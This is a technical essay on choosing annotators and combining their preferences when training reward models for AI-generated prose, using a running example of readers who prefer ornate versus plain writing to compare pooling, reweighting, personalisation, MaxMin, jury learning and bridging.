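If kappa is used as a rough approximation of $\rho$, the reliability is 0.68 for the three experts who judged each pair in Chakrabarty's experiment and 0.62 for the 19 general readers. New panels of the same sizes would therefore have reproduced the general readers' results almost as well as the experts'. With 100 general readers per pair, reliability would be about 0.90. Low agreement between individuals is a poor reason to dismiss the public, because the average preference of a large enough sample is still stable.

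The technique also leaves open who counts as a suitable observer. In 2008 the psychologist James Kaufman and colleagues found that students and expert poets rated the creativity of poems differently. Researchers who define creativity by the experts' ratings are choosing experts as the audience.

Even people who judge books for a living can reach opposite verdicts. In the 1970s the writer Chuck Ross typed out *Steps*, a Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the US National Book Award in 1969, and submitted it under another name. Fourteen publishers rejected it, including Random House, its original publisher.

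This story is weak evidence that experts can't recognise quality without a famous name, because publishers reject nearly all unsolicited manuscripts, sometimes after reading very little, and have to consider sales. If each publisher had a 5% chance of accepting an excellent unknown novel, all fourteen would reject it 49% of the time ($0.95^{14}$). The case does show that publishers and prize juries judge different things. Spangher and colleagues' dataset separates such signals into gatekeepers' verdicts, experts' selections and community votes. A developer who wants "expert taste" has to decide which of these experts to follow, and for what job.

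### Better written, or better to read

Experts and general readers may disagree partly because they interpret the question differently. Experts may take "better written" to be about craft, while general readers may take it to be about ease or pleasure. Hume noticed that evaluative words hide such differences. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but when critics discuss particular works, they find that they meant different things by those words.

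Van Paasschen and colleagues had people rate separately how beautiful each painting was and how much they would like to hang it at home, both from 1 to 7. Experts averaged 4.3 for beauty and 4.1 for liking, while novices averaged 3.8 and 3.6. Experts' ratings were half a point higher on both questions, so they both admired the works more and wanted them more than novices did. But these are averages over all the works, and a group that rates everything higher can still make the same pairwise choices as another group.

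The right question to ask readers depends on what the text is for. A developer of a tool that prepares stories for literary magazines should ask which passage is better written, because editors will judge the result. A developer of an app for reading on the bus should ask which passage people would rather go on reading. If experts and general readers agree on which passage they would go on reading, the app's developer may have no conflict to resolve, even if the two groups disagree about which is better written.

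Some experts also value things about writing that a reward model can't learn from their blind choices, which reflect only their judgment of the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI-generated excerpts. Many lost confidence in their judgment, and some began to see the purpose of writing in the process and the author's intention rather than in the quality of the text.

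### Four possible audiences

A developer can aim at experts, the general public, the product's actual users, or each reader separately. Each choice suits different products and makes different people bear the cost of a mismatch:

| Target audience | Suitable products | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Writing tutors, tools for work that professionals will judge | Readers who don't share expert taste |
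| The public | Public information, text for a broad and unknown audience | Minorities with different tastes |
| Actual users | Entertainment for an established audience | People who left or never joined |
| Each reader | Private reading, personal assistants | Readers whose taste the system misjudges or narrows |

For prompted AI prose, the choice of whom to serve affects experts more than general readers. If a developer serves the public by producing the AI text, 43% of general readers and 73% of experts get the version they judged worse. If the developer serves experts by producing the human text, those figures become 57% and 27%. The switch raises the share of disappointed general readers by 14 points and lowers the share of disappointed experts by 46. Because most audiences contain few experts, serving the public still disappoints fewer people overall. But counting people this way means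 treating every disappointment as equally serious, which is itself a decision about whose taste matters.

**Actual users.** A commercial product's past output affects who its users are, even though they seem the obvious audience to serve. Suppose an app starts with equal numbers of readers from groups A and B and produces ornate prose. If 2% of group A and 10% of group B leave each month, group A makes up about 74% of the remaining readers after a year. The remaining readers' votes would favour ornate prose by 67% to 33%, compared with 55% to 45% at the start, although nobody's taste has changed. A developer who wants to attract new readers should therefore also ask people who have left and people who never signed up.

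**Each reader separately.** Gârbacea argues for learning each person's preferences, which would serve minorities better without making the majority worse off, and cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised systems on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. In the running example, a developer could ask each reader to judge five pairs and assign those who chose the ornate passage at least three times to group A. This would place about 89% of readers correctly if the groups were equally large.

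Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation can trap people in filter bubbles, keep their values from changing and make them easier to manipulate. She proposes safety limits that apply to everyone. Levinson's argument raises a related worry about taste, that a system supplying only what a reader already likes may never show them anything better. The system could occasionally offer an expert's choice and let the reader decide whether to see more. Personalisation also can't settle what to write when many people share one text, such as a museum label or a published novel.

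Hume's distinction between faults and blameless differences suggests combining audiences. Experts could reject passages with clichés, contradictions or confused imagery, and the product's readers could then choose among the rest. The developer has to keep ornament itself off the experts' list of faults, or the experts will decide the dispute between groups A and B before any reader sees a passage.

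## Choosing annotators and the items they judge

Once a developer has chosen a target audience, the next task is to find people who represent it and passages that reveal their taste. The decisions build on one another, so it helps to take them in this order:

1. Name the target audience precisely enough to tell who belongs to it.
2. List the traits to record about each annotator.
3. Choose where to recruit.
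4. Set quotas, or plan to weight the answers.
5. Choose the passages.
6. Decide how many people judge each pair, and how many pairs each person judges.

The first step needs a description that a recruiter can check by asking people, such as "adults in Britain who have read three fantasy novels in the past year." "People who like stories" is too vague to check.

### Which traits to record

Several studies have found that traits like age, education and reading experience are poor guides to how a person will judge a text, although the surveys of taste suggest starting with them. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, then added either the person's age, gender, race and education,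 or an ID number for that person.

Traits helped a little when the training data included other ratings by the same person. The ID number helped much more, and adding traits to it made no substantial difference. For new people, traits barely helped at all. The small gain for familiar people came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits, so the model was using traits to identify individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) made the same objection earlier. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

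Traits can still help to predict averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each rating into three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{average for the text} + \text{shift due to traits} + \text{individual remainder}$$

If the remainders are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over $n$ people gives an average remainder with variance $\sigma^2/n$ but doesn't change the systematic shift. In three datasets about offensive language, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's ratings of the same text. When the researchers told language models about annotators' traits and had them reason about the effects, accuracy on individual ratings hardly changed (58.7% to 58.8%), but the squared error in predicting each text's average rating fell by a third.

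Wang and colleagues also found that people with the same trait and people with different traits agreed at nearly the same rate, with a gap of at most 3.1 points. Such a small gap may only mean that traits are a poor way to find groups with different standards. In the plain and ornate example, sorting people by education put 61% of them in the right group. Two people from the same education group would then agree only 1.2 points more often than two people from different ones, and education would explain about 1% of the variation in choices, even though the real groups would be as strongly opposed as before.

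Developers should use traits to recruit annotators and to check whether the sample resembles the target audience. They should sort annotators into taste communities by their answers, which are a better basis than traits if the annotators can all judge about 40 of the same pairs. Traits are the only option for sorting when each person judges just a few pairs, and they are enough when a trait defines the audience, as age does for stories for teenagers.

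Grouping by answers leaves the problem that no census counts people who like ornate prose. To estimate how common they are, the developer can show five pairs of passages to a sample that matches the audience on recorded traits, and count everyone who picks the ornate passage at least three times. This test catches 94% of group A but also includes 16% of group B. If 45% of the sample passes, group A's true share $s$ satisfies

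$$0.94s + 0.16(1 - s) = 0.45,$$

which gives about 37%. The correction matters here because a pooled reward model favours plain prose once group A supplies less than 40% of the labels.

### Where to recruit

| Source | Whose taste it tends to bring | What the developer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms | People online who do short paid tasks, often well educated | Traits, a stable ID, repeated judgments |
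| Hired professionals | People with similar training | The same, plus training and experience |
| Arena voters | AI enthusiasts, voting on their own prompts | Usually little about the voter |
| Upvotes | Regular visitors to one online community | Vote totals |

PRISM shows how much a developer can record about annotators on a crowd platform. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to chatbots and rated the answers. An ID links each rating to the person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and employment status, among other things. Employment status is a weak measure of class, since a surgeon and a cleaner can both have full-time jobs. The sample also leans towards White, Western and educated people. Lizardo's surveys of musical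 dislikes suggested that crowd workers can differ from the public in taste too.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare AI answers to their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues ranked models by the same method on data from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as zephyr-7b did significantly better. The different audience may be part of the reason, but the prompts also differed. PRISM encouraged people to discuss values and controversies, while arena users more often asked for help with programming and other tasks.

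Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling company for its Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The published breakdowns cover age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. The annotators were not professional writers, so a developer who wants expert taste would have to hire writers, preferably ones trained in different places.

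Upvotes are the cheapest source. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one, and applied several filters:

- They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals.
- They kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, because older stories have had more time to collect votes.
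- They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the time.

This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The best reward models picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. A separate analysis of the pairs found that winning stories tended to have witty or dark dialogue or to comment on themselves, while losing stories tended to explain an invented world at length. A devoted fantasy reader might want those explanations.

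The forum's taste carried over only weakly to other readers. Fein and colleagues had a reward model choose the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the story it rated best over the one it rated worst 56.4% of the time. The workers may have disagreed too much for any model to do very well. If they agreed with one another only 55% of the time, as general readers did in Chakrabarty's experiment, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match at most 66% of their choices.

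The same reward model was close to chance on four of five other sets of writing comparisons, including arena votes, where it scored 53.8%. Those sets consist largely of edited AI text, so the change in material may explain the result as much as the change in audience. Upvote totals also don't show who voted or whether the voters had read both stories, so a developer can't look for opposed groups among them.

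### Quotas and weights

A quota fixes in advance how many people to recruit from each category. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each in Britain and the United States to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate studies elsewhere so that countries with many crowd workers didn't dominate. None of these quotas covered education.

Zhang and colleagues tried to match education in Community Alignment, and found it the hardest trait to balance. Crowd workers tend to be well educated, and everyone needed enough English to follow the instructions. Among the American annotators, 77% had completed post-secondary education and 8% had gone no further than secondary school. The researchers then selected 2,215 people across the five countries who were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but about 77% of the Americans in this subset had still completed post-secondary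 education.

When recruiters can't fill a quota, the developer can weight the answers instead. Suppose half of the target audience has no degree, but only 200 of 1,000 annotators don't. Each of those 200 gets a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and everyone else gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{1562.5} = 640.$$

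People without degrees who do online annotation differ from those who don't, and weighting can't correct for these differences. It is also better to weight people than labels, because otherwise the people who judge the most pairs will have the most influence.

In simulations, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of PRISM participants, let each panel pick the chatbot it rated highest, and calculated how well that choice suited other participants. Small panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that people liked less. All-male panels tended to make worse choices for everyone else. Judged only by the whole population's average rating, panels of 100 White people in the United States did better than representative panels, but their choices were worse for non-White participants.

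### How annotators change a model

Kirk's panels chose among finished chatbots, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

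Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' by a similar margin. But these scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so the groups seem to have had different standards. Despite GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts, a model could meet one group's standard and still score lower with it.

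Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it suppresses minority views. Dataset size and random error could explain the results equally well. People disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so requiring unanimity would have left only about 260. Averaging may have beaten a single person's rating because it cancels random error, which would happen even if everyone had the same standard. The experiment also measured how toxic the models were, not how well they suited each group. It gives developers a good reason to keep every rating, but it doesn't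 show that doing so protects minority taste.

### Choosing the passages

Annotators can't reveal a taste for ornate prose if all the passages they see are plain. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with 21 language models, whose answers in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The 15,000 people they surveyed varied more when choosing among answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices differed widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across countries, so quotas by country alone would have missed most of the variation.

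Collecting more answers from a model in the usual way does little to fix this. Only 15% of sets of four answers contained one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used an AI judge to simulate people with particular values and fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on the usual answers barely learned those values, but when the answers were varied, the judge preferred the trained model to the original about 70% to 90% of the time. The method has not been tested in the same way on literary style, but the same reasoning applies.

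A developer can ask for plain and ornate versions of the same scene, again balancing their lengths. These deliberate contrasts make the conflict seem more common than it is in ordinary use, so the developer should add some pairs drawn at random from the model's normal output.

Liu and colleagues link preference collection to active learning, in which software uses earlier answers to choose the next comparison. This can reduce the number of labels needed to train a reward model. But the developer should choose the pairs used to measure agreement before anyone judges them, because selecting contentious pairs makes people look more opposed than they are. Benchmarks that keep only the pairs people agreed on make them look less opposed than they are.

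The pairs should also cover several genres, since groups that disagree about fantasy may agree about other genres. With ten pairs each from fantasy, crime, romance and travel writing, the developer can check whether the same people agree with each other in every genre. Within each genre, the pairs should differ from one another in plot and setting, so that a dislike of dragons isn't mistaken for a dislike of ornate prose.

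### Shared pairs and stable identifiers

Few preference datasets have enough pairs judged by more than one person to measure agreement between people. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so almost none of them judged the same pairs. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and half of its annotators made 67 or more comparisons.

If each annotator judged 67 pairs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, two annotators would share only about $67^2/1000 = 4.5$ pairs. It is better to give everyone the same core set and add some different pairs for each person, so that the reward model also learns from a wide range of texts.

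The core set has to be fairly large. If two people who would agree 38% of the time in the long run judge the same ten pairs, their measured agreement will typically be off by about 15 points, which is most of the difference between the 38% expected across groups and the 58% expected within group B. With 40 shared pairs, the typical error is about 8 points.

Each annotator also needs an identifier that stays the same across sessions, or the developer can't build an agreement matrix or check whether an annotator's taste is stable over time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges researchers to publish individual annotators' preferences and cites HelpSteer2, which at first contained only average scores and later added individual ones. A random code is enough, and the developer can store names and contact details separately.

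Identifiers also let researchers return to the same people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants to return after two years and compare models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from all participants' pooled preferences, and another had also learned each person's own. People preferred both to a generic model, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one.

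This is a reason not to assume that more detail about each annotator will help. It is weaker evidence about opposed tastes in prose, because the conversations were mostly about values, controversies and topics that participants chose. Half of PRISM's original participants had also made 19 comparisons or fewer, which may be too few to learn a person's taste. Some tastes may also have changed in two years.

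### How many people and comparisons

A few judges per item are not enough to study groups. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three Malaysians whether each of three answers was acceptable, for each of 107 prompts. At least two answers won majority approval for 79% of the prompts. They conclude that choosing a single best answer hides a wider consensus.

But participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval. The headline figure is therefore no evidence that people agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some rejected answers had coherent support.

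For agreement between groups, the developer can calculate the sample size in advance. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. To distinguish an agreement rate $p$ from 50%, the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.5 - p}\right)^2 = \frac{1.96}{(0.5 - p)^2}.$$

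The 1.96 in the first fraction sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single agreement or disagreement when both are about equally likely. For the 38% agreement between groups A and B, $n$ is about 140. For 46.5%, the unrounded estimate for expert and general readers, $n$ is about 1,600, almost 12 times as many comparisons, because that figure is less than a third as far from 50%.

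"Independent" is a demanding condition. It means that every comparison involves two new people and a new pair of passages, so 140 comparisons would need 280 people who each made one choice. In practice, the same people judge many pairs, and some agree with each other unusually often or rarely. If the same two people are compared on $m$ pairs, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

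where $\rho$ is the correlation between their agreement on one pair and on another. If agreement rates vary by about 11 points from one set of two people to the next, $\rho$ is about 0.05. With 20 pairs each, the factor is 1.95, so the developer needs about 270 comparisons instead of 140, or 3,100 instead of 1,600.

Matching each person with many others also adds less information than the number of matches suggests. If 50 members of group A and 50 of group B judge one pair of passages, there are 2,500 ways to match a member of A with a member of B. All of these matches depend on the same 100 choices, and in the running example they are worth only about 113 independent comparisons. An analysis that treats them as 2,500 independent comparisons would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. To avoid this, the developer can repeatedly resample people and pairs of passages, rather than individual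 matches, and see how much the agreement rate changes.

Even with unlimited annotators, if the groups' agreement varies by 15 points from one pair of passages to another, the developer would need at least 12 pairs to detect 38% agreement and about 144 to detect 46.5%.

For a conflict as strong as the one between groups A and B, a reasonable first study would have 50 people from each group judge the same 40 pairs, plus 20 pairs that vary from person to person. Each person would judge 20 of the shared pairs again a week later. If group A made up only a tenth of the audience, the developer would have to screen about 500 people to find 50 members, then weight their answers to a tenth of the total when estimating what the whole audience prefers.

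## Ways of combining the judgments

The developer has to decide what a score should estimate before computing it from the annotators' choices. Liu and colleagues list four possible targets, which are people's average preferences, a particular group's preferences, each individual's preferences, or a "robust aggregate" that no single group can distort too much. A formula can't settle this choice, because for some pairs of passages no score can please everyone.

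### Why one output can't satisfy both groups

Suppose a model writes ornate passages a fraction $q$ of the time and plain ones otherwise. Count readers as satisfied if they would have picked the style they got over the other one. The satisfied shares of groups A and B are

$$A: \; 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

Raising $q$ helps group A and hurts group B, so no value of $q$ satisfies more than half of both groups:

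| What the model writes | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Always ornate | 80% | 30% |
| Always plain | 20% | 70% |
| An even mix | 50% | 50% |
| Ornate for A, plain for B | 80% | 70% |

The option in the last row is possible only if different readers get different texts. Otherwise the developer has to favour one group, compromise between the two, or look for a third kind of passage that both groups like.

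A compromise can also fail everyone. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who disagreed about where a robot should go in a maze. A pooled reward model averaged their preferences, and the robot trained on it went to a place none of them wanted.

### Pooling with soft labels

The simplest method fits one score to everyone and assumes that a single ranking is good enough. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each passage, whereas a hard label records only which passage won the majority. If a share $s$ chose the ornate passage and the reward model gives it a probability $p$ of winning, the loss is

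$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big].$$

When a soft label records the share of votes each response received, the loss on that label equals the average of the ordinary loss over the individual votes. Soft labels therefore require almost no extra work, since training on each vote separately gives the same result.

With equal numbers from groups A and B, soft labels give the ornate passage a 55% chance of winning. Hard labels exaggerate its lead. If five people drawn at random judge each pair, the ornate passage wins the majority on 59% of pairs, and with 101 people it wins on 84%. The gap between the scores grows from 0.2 with soft labels to about 0.4 with five people and 1.7 with 101.

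Fang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. Hard labels did better on RewardBench, a general test of reward models (75.9% against 71.7%), but worse on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). Hard labels also made the reward model overconfident. Its average squared error on PPE-P was 0.295 with hard labels and 0.236 with soft labels. Predicting 50% every time would have given 0.25.

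Soft labels preserve the split between audiences in the reward model's score, but the trained model's writing doesn't reflect that split. With the weak penalty used earlier ($\tau = 0.05$), the trained model still writes ornate passages 98% of the time, so most of group B gets prose they don't want.

### Reweighting the groups

Reweighting also produces one score, but it corrects for a mix of labelers that doesn't match the audience. If group A makes up 30% of the audience but supplied half the labels, its labels get a weight of 0.6 in the loss and group B's get 1.4. The ornate passage then gets 45% of the weighted vote, so the model writes mostly plain prose.

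An experiment by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, suggests how much the mix matters. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, trained a single reward model on their choices, and varied the ratio of the groups:

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
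| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time one group was twice as large as the other. Reweighting could undo some of it, with some loss of precision.

The first row is consistent with the single-output limit, even though the model predicted both groups' choices well. On any pair where the groups disagree, a single score matches exactly one group's choice. The two accuracies add up to 137%, so if both groups judged the same test pairs, they agreed on at least 37% of them.

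Reweighting is unreliable near the 40% tipping point, where misestimating group A's share of the audience by a few percentage points can change which style the model mostly writes. The developer also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. Even perfect weights only determine which group's taste the model favors, so the other group still loses out.

### Separate reward models

A developer who can give readers different texts can train one reward model per group. This method assumes that a few groups describe people's tastes well. If the groups are unknown, the developer can find them while training:

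1. Start with two different reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that better predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat until people stop switching.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated annotators, 30 from each of two groups. In all three datasets, every annotator was in the right group after the fourth round. Real people are less consistent, so the developer still has to test the groups on new comparisons.

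In the running example, one model learns to favour ornate prose and the other plain prose. Readers can then choose a style from a menu, so nobody has to guess what they want. If the groups are equally large and readers choose according to their group's usual taste, 75% are satisfied on average, compared with 55% if everyone gets ornate prose.

Each reward model learns from only part of the data, even when learning about faults that everybody dislikes. The developer also has to train and test several versions of the language model. Storage needn't be a serious obstacle, because each version can be a small set of changes to a shared model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such versions from a single graphics processor.

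### Inferring a reader's taste from a few choices

Software can infer what a reader likes from earlier choices instead of using a menu. Suppose groups A and B are equally common, and people in A pick the ornate passage 80% of the time while people in B pick it 30% of the time. If a reader picks the ornate passage twice and the plain one once, each ornate choice multiplies the odds that the reader belongs to A by $0.8/0.3$, and the plain choice multiplies them by $0.2/0.7$. The odds become about 2 to 1, so the reader has a 67% chance of belonging to A and a 63.5% chance of picking the next ornate passage.

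Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning does something similar without a list of groups. An encoder network reads several of a person's comparisons and produces a list of numbers describing that person's taste, with an uncertainty for each. The reward model then scores a text using the text and these numbers. During training, a penalty keeps the numbers close to a common starting point unless the person's choices justify moving them.

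Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, half of whom preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small early language model, it correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. The test's design strongly favoured personalisation, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed.

Variational preference learning did much worse in newer tests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used more recent language models and datasets with two or four types of simulated user. Variational preference learning and pooling both scored about 62% with two types and about 57% with four. The pooled model had scored only about 50% in the original study, so the two studies' tests evidently differed in difficulty and their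 figures are not directly comparable.

With four types, the encoder stopped distinguishing between people in every setting the researchers tried, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model could predict choices fairly well from the text alone, so it learned to ignore the noisy information about the user. A developer may think such a system is personalised when it scores text the same way for every user, as a pooled model does.

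Kim and Kim's remedy is to create an imaginary opposite of each annotator by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, and to train the encoder to give the two mirror-image descriptions. This raised accuracy by about one point with two types of user and by between four and five points with four. The swap is also a useful check on any personalised model. If reversing all of a reader's past choices doesn't change the predictions, the model isn't using those choices.

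PAL, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever output is closer to it. The model learns a few typical ideal points, called prototypes, and describes each person as a mixture of them. For a new person, it only has to learn the mixture. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that political scientists have long used ideal points to describe voters' preferences.

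With one prototype at fully plain prose and another at fully ornate prose, a person with 85% of the weight on the ornate prototype has an ideal point of 0.85. Let the probability of choosing the ornate passage depend on the difference in squared distances, multiplied by 2:

$$P(\text{ornate}) = \sigma\big(2\,[a^2 - (1-a)^2]\big) = \sigma\big(2(2a-1)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the person's ideal amount of ornament. The 80% and 30% choice rates then put group A at 0.85 and group B at 0.29. But members of group B may want no ornament and sometimes choose by mistake, since random mistakes would also move their estimated ideal towards the middle. Showing them lightly ornamented passages would help distinguish the two explanations.

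PAL works well when a dataset contains clear groups. Chen and colleagues gave simulated users opposite tastes in colour by adding filters to images, and PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model. On a real dataset of judgments about summaries, PAL scored 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one.

This doesn't show that people agree about summaries. The dataset's makers gave annotators strict criteria and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough, which would have removed many differences in taste. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that extra prototypes can lower accuracy when each person has made too few judgments.

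Hirota and colleagues tested a simpler form of personalisation on the experts who disagreed strongly about business ideas. They showed language models up to nine example scores, either from the expert whose judgment the model had to predict or from other experts. The expert's own scores generally led to better predictions, especially with larger models. Part of the benefit may have come from learning how strict each expert was, and pairwise comparisons would remove that part. However, the personalised judges also did better at the coarser task of picking out strong ideas, where strictness should matter less. For technical validity, their score rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

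In the running example, asking each reader to make five choices sorts about 89% of readers correctly. If the model then writes in each group's preferred style, about 70% of readers are satisfied, close to the 75% possible with perfect sorting. However, readers must answer questions before they get any benefit. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed in a simulated robot task.

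### Maximising the worst-off group's score

A developer who has to serve everyone with one model can try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF to do this. It first learns a reward model for each group. Then, at every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score, while keeping the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The method assumes that the groups' scores are comparable.

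In one experiment with film reviews, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooling their judgments produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. A review can be both, so the experiment is stronger evidence that MaxMin can satisfy a neglected but compatible taste than that it can resolve a conflict between tastes.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. After pooled training on groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, the larger group preferred the new answers 55% of the time and the smaller group 45%. With MaxMin, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The experiment used only 50 test prompts, so each figure could easily be off by about seven percentage points.

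The method has a more basic problem when groups have opposed tastes. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which writing the method selects. Group A's score for ornate prose is 1.39 higher than for plain prose, and group B's is 0.85 lower. Suppose there is no penalty and the developer sets both groups' scores for plain prose to zero. Any ornate writing gives group B a negative average, so the best solution is to write only plain prose. If the developer instead sets both groups' scores for ornate prose to zero, any plain writing gives group A a negative average, so the best solution is to write only ornate prose.

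The developer can avoid this by comparing satisfaction instead of raw scores. Both groups are then 50% satisfied when the model writes an even mix, which is the best possible result for the worse-off group. Poddar and colleagues used a similar correction. They replaced each user's raw scores with the predicted chance that the user would prefer an output to other outputs.

The even mix satisfies 50% of people overall, compared with 55% for ornate prose alone. That reduction may be acceptable to protect a minority, but the rule gives the same protection to a group of any size. If a handful of careless annotators form their own group, they can make the whole model learn preferences they don't really have.

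### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of audience explicit. A model learns to predict how individual annotators would judge an item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who match it.

If five of 12 jurors come from group A and seven from group B, the expected number of votes for an ornate passage is $5 \times 0.8 + 7 \times 0.3 = 6.1$, a narrow majority. If one seat moves from A to B, the expected number falls to 5.6 and the plain passage wins. Changing the seats is mathematically close to reweighting, but readers and critics can understand "five seats out of 12" more easily than a weight in a loss function, and they can object to it.

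The method assumes that the simulated jurors resemble real people. Traits such as age and education predict individual judgments poorly, so a juror based on a real annotator's past choices is more credible than one described as "a woman of 60 with a degree". Adding jurors doesn't fix errors they share. If the model mispredicts group A's judgments, all five jurors from that group will probably be wrong in the same way.

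### Rewarding only what both groups like

Another rule, often called bridging, rewards an output only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, uses this idea to decide which notes to display. The rule works only if these people share enough preferences to train a model on.

If the rule requires a majority in each group, neither the plain nor the ornate style passes. The reward model then learns nothing about ornament from these pairs, and training rewards only qualities both groups prefer, such as coherent plots and correct grammar. The language model keeps the style it had before, which favors group A if that style was ornate.

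A less strict version scores each output by its lowest approval in either group. The ornate passage gets 30% and the plain one 20%, so this version favours ornate prose even though most of group B rejects it. A developer who wants common ground should therefore require a minimum level of approval from each group. The main drawback is that writing that one group loves and the other hates never earns a reward.

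When several outputs are acceptable, the developer should also avoid rewarding only one. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted the answers labelled A 212 times, those labelled B 220 times and those labelled C 193 times. But when the researchers picked one winner per prompt, A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times.

The lopsided result probably comes from how the researchers broke ties, which are common with three judges. If people had accepted each answer independently at these rates and every tie had gone to the answer with the earlier letter, the expected wins would be about 58, 35 and 14. Similar arbitrary choices in a preference dataset could teach a reward model to reject answers that people like almost as much as the winner.

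### Predicting the spread of opinion

The last method, Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, predicts how much people disagree about an output as well as how much they like it on average. It gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number, so a cautious developer can favour outputs that few people strongly dislike.

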